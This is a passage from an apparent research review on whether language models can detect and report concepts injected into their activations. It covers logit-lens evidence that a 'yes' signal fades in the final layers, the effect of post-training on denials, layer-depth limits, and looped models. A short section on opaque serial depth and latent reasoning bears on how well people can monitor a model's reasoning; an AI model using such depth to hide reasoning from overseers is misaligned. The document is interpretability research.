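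*Introspection or entropy?*, a post about smaller tests on open models, reports a result consistent with this. Its concept-mismatch test injected one concept, such as "oceans", and asked about another, such as "masquerades". The models said "yes" about as often as when the question named the injected concept. The post concludes that the models were not reading their internal states, but a model that can notice an injection without identifying its content would give the same result.

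The concept's content may still play some role. In Gemma 3 27B, some of the evidence carriers respond to particular concepts, and returning the carriers to normal lowered the forced identification rate from 57.7 to 38.3 percent. The network therefore uses information about the concept in these layers, but this does not show that the model can access that information when it reports what it detected.

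### Which tokens receive the injection

The imagined state forms at the last token of the question, where the model computes the first word of its answer. Most experiments inject the concept at a different token or at many tokens at once.

| Study | Tokens that receive the vector |
|---|---|
| Lindsey | The line break before "Trial 1" and everything after it, including the reply |
| Macar and colleagues | Their formula for the injection does not single out any tokens |
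| Zou and colleagues | One of ten words in the prompt |
| Singh and colleagues | The final question, and in Gemma 3 27B also the reply |
| Lederman and Mahowald | The token before "Trial 1" and everything after it; in one experiment, only up to the end of the user's message |

Other studies also inject into text that comes before the model's answer. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues switch the injection off before the model writes anything. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) restricts the vector to one sentence when it tests whether models can locate an injection or compare the strengths of injections. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) adds the same vector to every token of a chosen sentence in the 64-layer OLMo 3 32B and reads the answer at the last token of the prompt.

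Injecting at earlier tokens doesn't give the first word of the answer more layers, since attention carries the effects only into higher layers. But several tokens can process the vector in parallel, and the last token can then collect the results. In the experiment by Zou and colleagues, the router heads attended mainly to the token after the injected word, which apparently already held some of the relevant information. Other tokens can't process a state that exists only at the answering token, although that state also doesn't have to be moved from one token to another.

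*Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) injects a concept at only one token, but it first fine-tunes a 7-billion-parameter model to report injections. Its results therefore show what a model can learn to do rather than what it can do without such training. No published test seems to limit the injection to the answering token in a model without this training.

Such a test should be feasible. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) lists steering at only the last prompt token among the standard methods for changing a model's behaviour. For a Gemma model, it sets the maximum steering factor at 50 for that token alone and at 5 for all prompt tokens, so a single token may need a much stronger injection. Researchers could inject at the last token, one layer at a time, and read only the scores of "yes" and "no" for the first word of the answer. If they used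 the same set of vectors at every layer and checked that each still affected the network, the highest layer at which the model reliably noticed them would show how few remaining layers are enough.

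## Signals that appear in the middle layers and fade before the answer

When a model answers "no", an experiment that scores only the answer cannot show whether the network never registered the injection or registered it in one layer and lost the result in a later one. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues looked for the second case by reading the intermediate layers, and found a strong "yes" signal there even though the model almost always answered "no".

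### A "yes" that does not reach the output

The model was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a 64-layer version of Qwen for programming. The researchers made vectors for nine concepts, including cats, bread, fear and truth, by comparing the model's activations on requests to talk about the concept with its activations on requests to talk about anything. They added a vector at layers 21 to 42 while the model processed a first message explaining the experiment, followed by a fixed, almost empty reply. Then they stopped the injection, asked the model whether it detected an injected thought in its previous message, and started its answer with "The answer is".

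The text was the same with and without an injection, and the model wrote nothing while the vector was active, so any effect on the answer had to come through the key-value cache of the earlier tokens. The probability that the next word was "yes" was 0.2 percent without an injection and 0.3 percent with one. Noticing this difference by sampling would require thousands of answers.

The logit lens results were very different. In injected runs, the probability of "yes" began to rise at about layer 48, six layers above the highest injection layer. The gap between injected and normal runs was widest at layers 58 to 62, where "yes" approached 100 percent. The gap then shrank sharply in the last two or three layers. The curves had a similar shape under the other prompts the researchers tried.

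Lederman and Mahowald saw a late drop in two much larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They took trials in which the model had denied an injection and used the logit lens to track the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no". In the middle layers, this ratio was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as in runs without an injection, but it fell in the late layers. An appendix to the paper reports an increase of a million to a trillion times, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

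The ratio of "yes" to "no" can rise a hundredfold, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, while "no" remains far more likely. Lederman and Mahowald also selected trials that ended in "no", so a low ratio at the end is unsurprising. The earlier rise is better evidence, because the ratio mostly stayed at or below its normal level when they injected concepts before ordinary questions whose answer is "no".

### How the prompt changes the answer

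In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a change of prompt brought much of the hidden signal into the output. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues added a document to the first message that explained how a transformer can use its earlier internal states and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With this document, an injection raised the probability of "yes" to 39.9 percent. Without an injection it was 0.8 percent, only 0.6 points higher than before. The researchers summarise such pairs of numbers as a balanced accuracy:

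accuracy = ½ [P(yes | injection) + P(no | no injection)]

Guessing gives 50 percent. The model scored 50.1 percent without the document and about 69.6 percent with it.

The document also made the injected message longer, which gave the vector more tokens to act on. To check whether length was the cause, the researchers replaced the document with meaningless filler of the same length, an upbeat text about gardening, a poetic text about attention, or a history of introspection in human psychology. None of these raised accuracy above 57 percent. With the poetic text, the model was 47 percent likely to say "yes" without an injection, and an injection made "yes" less likely.

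The wording of the question mattered as much as the document. When the researchers asked only whether a concept seemed particularly salient, accuracy was 68 percent with no document and 72 to 84 percent with one, and the meaningless filler gave the best result. This vague question may avoid triggering a learned denial, but if the injected concept is still active, the model can answer "yes" without registering that anything was done to it.

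The model apparently could not tell what kind of intervention had taken place. It did about as well when the prompt claimed that the researchers had retrained its weights towards a concept as when the prompt correctly described an injection. Details in the prompt could still matter. *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, an earlier vgel.me blog post about the same model, reported that injecting "cat" raised the probability of "yes" to 53 percent with the informative document. The probability was 22 percent when the prompt gave the wrong location for the injection.

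### How much the late layers reveal about the concept

To test identification, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave the model a numbered list of the nine concepts plus "no injection" and asked for the number of the right one. They shuffled the list between trials, so a vector that simply makes the model more likely to write "fear" would not lead it to the right digit. They then measured the mutual information between the injected concept i and the chosen concept j:

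MI = Σ P(i, j) log₂ [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))]

A model that always chose "truth" would be right one time in nine but score 0 bits. A model that identified nine equally likely concepts perfectly would score log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. At layer 62, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 0.61 bits without the informative document and 1.05 bits with it. The best of 24 combinations of question and document gave 1.66 bits, 52 percent of the maximum.

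The score came from a few concepts. With the informative document, the lens showed "programming" 99.7 percent of the time when that was the injected concept, but also 43 percent of the time on average across all nine concepts. For love, the figures were 38.9 and 4.8 percent. The lens was almost never correct for bread and cats. An injection of "cat" could still make "yes" more likely than "no", so this is another case in which a model can detect an injection without naming its content.

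These figures come from the logit lens two layers below the output, so they do not measure what a user would see. Information about the concept peaked at layers 61 and 62 and dropped sharply in the last two layers, much as the "yes" did.

Lederman and Mahowald object that such a reading shows only that the effects of an injection persist, not that the model recognises them. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. They claim the network carries information about which concept they injected and can use it to answer, but they leave open whether anything in the network represents the concept as an injected thought.

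### Ruling out a general push towards "yes"

An injection might make the model more likely to say "yes" to anything. To test this, the researchers asked unrelated questions after the same injections. The probability of a "yes" changed by less than 0.2 percentage points for questions with a clear answer, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and by at most 8 points for matters of taste or definition, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza.

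Answers to four control questions that the model often gets wrong, including whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 points. With some prompts, they shifted more than answers to the question about the injection. With the informative document, answers to the injection question shifted by 39.1 points, more than those to any control question. An injection therefore seems to disturb answers the model is unsure about, which could explain part of the effect under other prompts.

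Random vectors of the same length as the concept vectors raised the probability of "yes" by 0.24 points on average over 16 prompts, compared with 21.1 points for concept vectors. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) points out that controls of this kind are weak because vectors of equal length can damage the computation by different amounts. A random direction may disturb the later layers less than a meaningful one, so the concept vectors' larger effect could partly reflect greater disruption. However, disruption alone would not help the model pick the right concept from a list.

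### A reversed prompt effect in Llama

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues repeated the main experiments on two models with 80 layers. The table gives accuracy for the direct question about an injected thought. The last column gives the highest identification score under any prompt.

| Model | Layers | Injection layers | Accuracy without the informative document | Accuracy with it | Highest information about the concept |
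|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 64 | 21–42 | 50.1% | 69.6% | 1.66 bits, layer 62 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 80 | 26–53 | 55% | 88.6% | 1.19 bits, layer 78 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80 | 26–53 | 75.2% | 37.9% | 0.92 bits, layer 78 |

All three models lost part of the signal in their final layers, but adding a document to the prompt affected them differently. In Qwen2.5-72B, every document helped, including the one about gardening. Without a document, that model's accuracy was close to chance here too, which may explain why Singh and colleagues did not reproduce the effect in it.

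Llama detected injections well without help but did worse than chance with the informative document. Its false-positive rate rose to 97 percent, and its accuracy of 37.9 percent implies that it answered "yes" in about 73 percent of trials with an injection. The document made the model more likely to report injections in general, but an actual injection made it less likely to do so.

A prompt that encourages a model to report its states can reveal a hidden signal in one model and produce false reports in another. Without the control runs, in which nothing was injected, the change in Llama would have looked like an improvement.

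### Could this be ordinary sharpening?

The last layers of a language model normally adjust its prediction, whatever the question. The drop in "yes" might be one more case of this, but the simplest version of the explanation fails. Suppose the last layers only multiply all scores by a positive factor k. Then

ln [P(yes) / P(no)] = k (s_yes − s_no)

where s_yes and s_no are the scores before the adjustment. If "yes" leads by 3 points, its probability against "no" is 95 percent. Doubling the scores raises this to 99.8 percent, and halving them lowers it to 82 percent. "Yes" stays ahead either way. To get from nearly 100 percent at layer 60 to an average of 39.9 percent at the output, the last layers must have favoured "no" over "yes" in at least some runs, provided that the lens was right about layer 60.

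Suppression neurons, which lower the scores of particular tokens, could cause the signal to fade. Training text contains few examples of AI systems correctly reporting an altered internal state, so the last layers may have learned to suppress "yes" as an implausible continuation. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues list this among their hypotheses, along with the possibility that models default to a cautious "no" when a question is unlike anything in their training, but they tested neither.

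The last layers seem to suppress "yes" fairly generally. In the earlier experiments at vgel.me, the "yes" signal fell in the last two layers in every scenario. Even without an injection, it had risen somewhat between about layers 52 and 61, so some of what the last two layers removed was a false alarm. An earlier rise, at layers 46 to 52, appeared only with a strong injection and a long prompt, which makes it a more specific sign of detection.

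Information about the concept also fades. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues calculated this information after removing the "no injection" option and rescaling the remaining probabilities. If the last layers had only raised the score of "no injection", these steps would have cancelled the change and the measured information would have stayed the same. So the last layers must also have made the nine concepts harder to tell apart. A habit of denying injections would not obviously have this effect.

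### A learned habit of denial

Developers train a language model in several stages. Pretraining on large amounts of text produces a base model. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers to make the better one more likely and the worse one less likely. The stages after pretraining, known together as post-training, could teach a model to deny having thoughts.

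*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* compares these training stages. The base version of Gemma 3 27B claimed to detect a thought in 42.3 percent of trials without an injection and in about 40 percent of trials with one, so its answers contained no information about the injection. In OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers released a copy from every stage, the base and fine-tuned versions also produced many false positives. The false-positive rate fell to about zero only after preference training, when the model still detected some injections.

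Macar and colleagues retrained the fine-tuned OLMo model in several ways, using 5,000 pairs of answers, to find out which part of the training was responsible. The table shows the detection rate minus the false-positive rate, which is zero for a model that performs at chance.

| Further training | Detection minus false positives (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | −11.5 |
| Imitating the better answers | −13.5 |
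| Preference training | +14.4 |
| Preference training with the labels shuffled | +0.6 |
| Preference training with the labels reversed | −21.8 |

The subject of the preference pairs hardly mattered. Pairs about mathematics alone produced some discrimination (+7.8 points), as did multilingual pairs alone (+14.9). Leaving out the safety examples reduced the effect only slightly. Preference training evidently did more than teach the model to deny having thoughts.

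The base models answered "yes" indiscriminately. Post-training gave them a default "no", and an injection could then make a visible difference by removing that default. These results contradict the idea that the base model reports its states honestly and post-training silences it. Pretraining may still supply some of the underlying ability. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* cites a study of OLMo in which the ability to tell which sentence had received random disturbances emerged during pretraining.

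Yet the default "no" also hides correct detections. Macar and colleagues trained five finished models further on about 1,000 preference pairs, in which the preferred answer affirmed having some functional counterpart of thoughts or feelings and the other denied it. Detection improved in all five at a moderate injection strength, and false alarms stayed near zero. Training on pairs that favored an emotional tone instead produced many false alarms, and training on pairs that favored tentative wording had no effect. They also raised detection by reducing a model's general tendency to refuse requests.

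Their strongest result came from training a single vector, which they added to the output of one MLP in Gemma 3 27B on every trial while keeping the rest of the model fixed. During training, the model had to report and name an injected thought when there was one and answer "no" when there was not. On 100 concepts held out of training, the best vector raised detection by about 75 percentage points and the rate of both detecting and correctly naming the concept by about 55, with no false alarms.

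This vector was the same on every trial, so it carried no information about whether the current trial contained an injection. That information had to come from the existing layers. The vector helped even when the injection came in a later layer than the vector. Macar and colleagues conclude that it mostly makes the model more assertive when there is something to report, and leaves the underlying mechanism largely unchanged.

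The gates that maintain the default "no" in Gemma cannot easily explain the late drop in Qwen, because they start too early. They first appear at layer 45 of 62, about three quarters of the way through the model. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, "yes" only starts to appear at that relative depth, and it keeps its lead for another ten layers or more before the reversal in the last two or three layers. Some of Gemma's gates do lie near the output, and Qwen's may be in different places, so the two effects could still overlap. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues have not tested whether the same features are responsible for both.

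### Is the lens misleading?

The logit lens is more trustworthy at layer 60 of 64 than in the middle of a network, because few layers remain that could change the format of the residual stream. But the final layers often make unusually large additions to the stream. The lens could show "yes" for a vector that these layers would normally convert into something else, and the apparent drop would then only correct the lens's earlier misreading. "Yes" also rises in runs without an injection, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

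A faulty lens cannot explain the whole result. The researchers applied the same lens to injected and normal runs, so a large difference between the two must reflect a difference in the residual stream. The text was identical, so only the injection could have caused that difference. The network therefore held information about the injection at layer 60, though it is less certain that this information already amounted to the answer "yes".

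The change of prompt provides some support that does not depend on the lens, because with the informative document, the difference between 0.8 and 39.9 percent appeared in the model's output probabilities.

### Why depth does not explain these missing reports

Adding a document to the prompt raised the share of injections to which Qwen2.5-Coder-32B answers "yes" from 0.3 to 39.9 percent. The model has 64 layers in both cases, so the lower rate does not reflect a lack of depth. The trained vector in Gemma supports the same conclusion. In both models, the signal formed early enough to affect the answer, and something other than the number of layers prevented it from doing so.

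In a 60-layer model with the same proportions, "yes" would appear at about layer 45 and lead most clearly at layers 54 to 58. An answer that looked settled at layer 56 could still change before the output. A "no" from such a model is therefore weak evidence that the network did not register the state.

This applies only where a signal formed. In Gemma 3 27B, the strongest gate stayed more active for concepts that the model rarely or never detected, so the early evidence for those concepts may have been too weak. The injected states also began at earlier tokens, so the result may not hold for a state that first appears at the answering token.

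### An experiment to separate the explanations

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest repeating their protocol on the base and post-trained versions of the same model. OLMo 3.1 32B would suit this well, because researchers could follow "yes" through the layers after every stage of training. If post-training causes the drop, the drop should be weak or absent in the base model and appear after fine-tuning or preference training. If pretraining causes it, the base model should show it too. However, the base model's middle layers might not differ between injected and normal runs, in which case there would be no signal to fade.

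The same experiment should include ordinary questions whose answer is "yes", asked in the same format and answered with similar final confidence. General sharpening or calibration should affect these questions too, while a habit of denial should mainly affect questions about the model itself.

To avoid relying on the lens, researchers could change the last layers directly. They would measure how much the last three layers add along the direction that separates "yes" from "no" when the model answers the ordinary questions, then substitute that amount when it answers the question about an injection. If the model then answered "yes" after an injection and "no" without one, the last layers had been suppressing a usable answer. If it answered "yes" in both cases, they had been correcting a false alarm. If the answers hardly changed, the "yes" at layer 60 was probably a product of the lens.

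## What later tokens can read from earlier ones

A user may also ask about a state that formed earlier in the conversation, such as what the model was representing when it began its last answer. The injections that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues cached also belonged to an earlier message. Later tokens can read such a state only in layers above the one where it formed, so adding tokens does not give the network more layers to process it.

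### The key-value cache

When a model processes a token, it stores the keys and values from its attention heads in a key-value cache, so that the same heads can read them at later tokens. The cache saves computation but adds no abilities, because the model would get the same result by reprocessing the whole text for every new token.

Each layer has its own part of the cache. The keys and values of layer l come from h(l−1), the stream as that layer receives it. A state written by layer s first appears in h(s), so layer s+1 is the first whose keys and values can contain it. If a representation of the sea forms at layer 40, later tokens can read it only at layer 41 and above, even if the model computed it a thousand tokens ago.

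*Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (Fan, Lavril and colleagues, 2020) identifies this ordering as a basic limitation of transformers. The confidence experiments on Gemma 3 27B fit the ordering, since steering at the token that produced the rating worked best about ten layers higher than steering at the earlier line break.

The following table shows a six-layer network processing three tokens, where layer 3 writes a state at token 1. Each number is the maximum number of layers that can have worked on that state by that point.

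| Layer | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | State forms | No access | No access |
| 1–2 | Not yet formed | No access | No access |

The numbers increase from one layer to the next but not from one token to the next. A hundred more tokens would add a hundred columns, each with a 3 at the top. In the 60-layer model, the top number would be 20 for every later token. The s in the depth condition therefore stays the same however many tokens come before the answer.

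Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure this limit more finely. They break a network into operations on at most two numbers and count the longest chain of operations between one readable token and the next. Adding four numbers, for example, takes two steps, because the network can add two pairs at the same time and then combine the results. For Gemma 3 27B with T tokens of text, they calculate an upper bound of

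depth = 11,322 + 20 log₂ T

This gives 11,522 steps for 1,024 tokens and 11,662 for 131,072 tokens. Making the text 128 times longer lengthens the chain by about 1 percent, and only because attention adds up more numbers.

Extra tokens can still help in another way. If the sea comes up before the user has asked anything, the model can connect that state with the question only at the question's tokens or later. At those tokens, the model can work out what the user is asking in its lower layers, by the time the state becomes readable at layer 41.

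### Millions of routes of the same length

The informative document that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues showed to their models contains an argument by Janus, a pseudonymous writer, from 2025. Information in a transformer can move up through the layers and across to later tokens, in any order. If it has to move up n layers and across m tokens, the number of possible routes is

C(m+n, n) = (m+n)! / (m! n!)

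In the small network above, the keys and values of layer 4 are the first that can contain the state. To get from there at token 1 to the attention of layer 5 at token 3, information has to move up one layer and across two tokens, which gives C(3, 1) = 3 routes:

- Token 3 reads token 1 in layer 4 and carries the result up in its own residual stream.
- Token 2 reads token 1 in layer 4, and token 3 reads token 2 in layer 5.
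- Token 1 carries the state up in its own stream, and token 3 reads it in layer 5.

The 60-layer model has about 20 million routes from the keys and values of layer 41 to the attention of layer 60 at a token ten positions later. Janus concludes that language models can, in principle, introspect on their earlier internal states. The argument does show that later tokens have access to those states, and the cached injections confirm that this access can affect an answer.

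However, all 20 million routes pass through the same 19 layers. They give the network many ways to transform and recombine the information, but none contains more sequential steps than a direct route. The argument therefore rebuts the objection that past states are inaccessible, but not the objection that too few layers remain to process them.

A state that later tokens can read may still have little influence on them. Csordás and colleagues found that later tokens in Llama 3.1 70B depend little on upper-half layers. If the same is true of another model, a state that forms in its upper half may have little influence on later tokens.

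### Recomputing a state from the text

A later token can sometimes recompute a state from the text instead of reading the earlier result. Fan and colleagues tested how well this works by giving a network 100 random moves of an agent on a small grid and asking for the agent's final position. A person could write down the position and update it after each move, but in a transformer each update moves the information up one layer, so the network soon runs out of layers. It can instead compute the position from all the moves at once, but this is hard because the effect of a step forward depends on which way the agent is facing.

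The standard transformer was right 68 percent of the time, while a modified version, the Feedback Transformer, was always right. The Feedback Transformer combines the vectors from all layers at each token into a single memory, which every layer can read at later tokens, so information from the top layer can reach layer 1 at the next token. But it has to process tokens one at a time during training, while a standard transformer can process them in parallel.

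Fan and colleagues also tested both models on short computer programs with three variables whose values changed from line to line. The standard transformer scored 33.7 percent with four layers and 47.4 percent with eight. The Feedback Transformer scored 99.1 percent.

Recomputation could give a self-report more layers to work with. If the user's text hints at the sea, a later token with more context might form a representation of the sea at layer 25, which leaves 35 layers above it. But the answer would describe this new state, and would match the earlier state only if the text had produced both. An injected concept leaves no trace in the text, so recomputation cannot explain how a model detects an injection that has already ended.

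### Returning to layer 1 through text

In a standard transformer, information from the upper layers can get back to layer 1 only by influencing which token the model writes. That token carries very little of it. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the maximum is

log₂ 128,000 ≈ 17 bits

A single token can carry at most about 17 bits. A residual stream of 8,192 numbers, stored in 16 bits each, takes up 131,072 bits, about 7,700 times as much. A ten-token sentence could carry 170 bits only if every token in the vocabulary were equally likely at each position, which is never the case in meaningful text. A "yes" or "no" answer conveys at most one bit.

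Models that reason in writing before they answer use this path repeatedly. If the model writes "sea", the next pass starts with that word at layer 1, and all 60 layers can work on how it relates to tax. But the original state must first have influenced the choice of that word in the layers above 40. Anything the model then infers from the word depends on its earlier output, so that inference is not self-report in the sense used here.

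Written reasoning might help a model give a genuine self-report by letting it do other parts of the task first. Suppose the model first writes that the conversation has been about tax. Later tokens can then represent the topic in their lower layers and still read the sea from the cache from layer 41 upwards. Comparing the two might take fewer layers, which would lower r in the depth condition and leave s unchanged. This is a conjecture based on the architecture, and no experiment supports it yet.

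### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Theorists have studied how these ways of adding computation differ as the input gets longer. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys results that compare transformers with circuits of simple logic gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of "and", "or", "not" and majority-vote gates can solve with a fixed depth and a number of gates that grows polynomially with the input length n.

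*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) adds results for padding (blank tokens after the input) and looping (repeating a block of layers). The table combines the two sets of results. The results assume numerical precision that grows slowly with n, and some also assume an idealised form of attention.

| What the transformer has | Problems it can solve |
|---|---|
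| A fixed number of layers | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| The same, with polynomially many padding tokens | Exactly TC⁰ |
| A fixed number of layers and about log n written tokens | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| A fixed number of layers and polynomially many written tokens | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| A block repeated about log n times, with padding | Exactly TC¹, where circuit depth may grow with log n |

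Padding tokens add width but no depth, because the network can process them in parallel. The tokens of a long question likewise add only width to the processing of a state stored in the cache. Tokens the model writes add depth, because it must produce each one before computing the next, but a small number of them does not take the model beyond TC⁰. Most theorists believe that TC⁰ is smaller than the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, though Kolaitis and Sengupta note that nobody has proved it.

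In a companion paper, *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) compared the effects of depth and width in trained networks. Each network read a sequence of reorderings of five items and had to give their combined effect. Adding about five layers doubled the sequence length that networks could handle with at least 95 percent accuracy. Doubling the width of a six-layer network added only about seven tokens to that length.

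None of this establishes whether 20 layers are enough to notice a representation of the sea. The theorems concern inputs that grow without limit, and a fixed number of layers can be enough for a small problem. For example, by Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, a 32-layer transformer could determine whether two points are connected in any network of up to 128 points, although it would need about two million padding tokens. A trained model may also never learn a computation that its layers could perform.

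### Recurrence in brains

Brain circuits can send a signal back through the same neurons many times. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary on the workspace findings, Dehaene and Naccache call the near absence of such recurrent activity in Claude a key difference from the brain. They suggest the difference may matter less than it seems, because successive layers can carry out a series of steps, as recurrent activity does over time, and because the model's output returns to it as input.

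Gurnee and colleagues argue that a layered network can do whatever a recurrent network does in as many steps as there are layers. It can also do more in the same number of steps, because each layer can have its own weights, while a recurrent network reuses the same ones. For longer computations, the model has to write out intermediate results one token at a time, which limits how much information it can carry forward.

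Attention can retrieve a state from far back in the text if a lower layer computed it, whereas human working memory fades within seconds. A person can think about a single idea for minutes but loses track of earlier ones. A language model can still access old states, but it has a limited number of layers to process them.

### Models that loop

Looped models bring recurrence into the forward pass. If the 60-layer model ran its whole stack four times, the representation of the sea formed at layer 40 of the first loop would have 20 + 3 × 60 = 200 layers ahead of it instead of 20, because the full residual stream would return to layer 1 at the start of each new loop. Looping could also allow a circuit to detect a state that forms just after the circuit's layers, because the state would pass through them in the next loop.

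Latent reasoning has a similar effect. In one version, the model uses its final vector as the next input without turning it into a token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that information can then move from later layers back to earlier ones, as well as up through the layers and across token positions, without passing through readable text.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, find that the depth of open models has grown slowly in recent years, and that no open model that reasons in ordinary text exceeds 17,000 steps between readable tokens. Latent reasoning would multiply the depth of one forward pass by the number of latent steps. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the company's current frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth. Some reports suggest that Astra is looped.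 Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's best earlier models, which may have been shallower than GPT-4.

A model's measured depth can depend heavily on which intermediate steps count as readable. Google's DiffusionGemma, for example, revises a whole block of text over several rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) estimates its depth at up to 28.6 times that of the matching Gemma 4 model if nobody can interpret the intermediate rounds, but only 1.1 times if they are readable. This distinction matters to someone monitoring the model's reasoning, but for self-report, how much of a state each round passes to the next matters more.

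### Self-report in a looped model

If a lack of layers were the main obstacle to self-report, looped models should get better at it with more loops. *Loop as a Bridge* (Chen, Liu and Shao, 2026) tested this on Ouro models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and on versions trained for reasoning, running each with one to eight loops.

In one experiment, the models had to judge whether answers to maths problems were correct and whether other answers were safe. With more loops, their stated judgements generally became more accurate, while probes trained to read the same information from the models' activations became slightly less accurate. The gap in accuracy between the probes and the stated judgements therefore narrowed, but partly because the information became harder to read from the activations.

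The other experiment followed Lindsey's injection method with 50 concepts and 64 trials for each. The researchers injected each concept in a single loop and subtracted the false alarm rate from the detection rate. Detection tended to improve with more loops, but the models were more likely to detect a concept when it was injected closer to the final loop. They got better at naming it only when it was injected in the final loop.

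The layer budget alone would predict the opposite, since an injection in the first of eight loops leaves the most layers for processing. The naming result probably has the same cause as in Gemma 3 27B, where a late injection raises the score of the concept's name almost directly. The detection result is harder to explain. Later loops may erase the injected vector, or Ouro may never have learned to carry information about an unexpected state from one loop to the next. Measuring how much of the concept a probe can still recover after each loop would help distinguish these explanations. Chen and colleagues caution that their results come from a single family of looped models, and that other training methods might lead to better self-reports.
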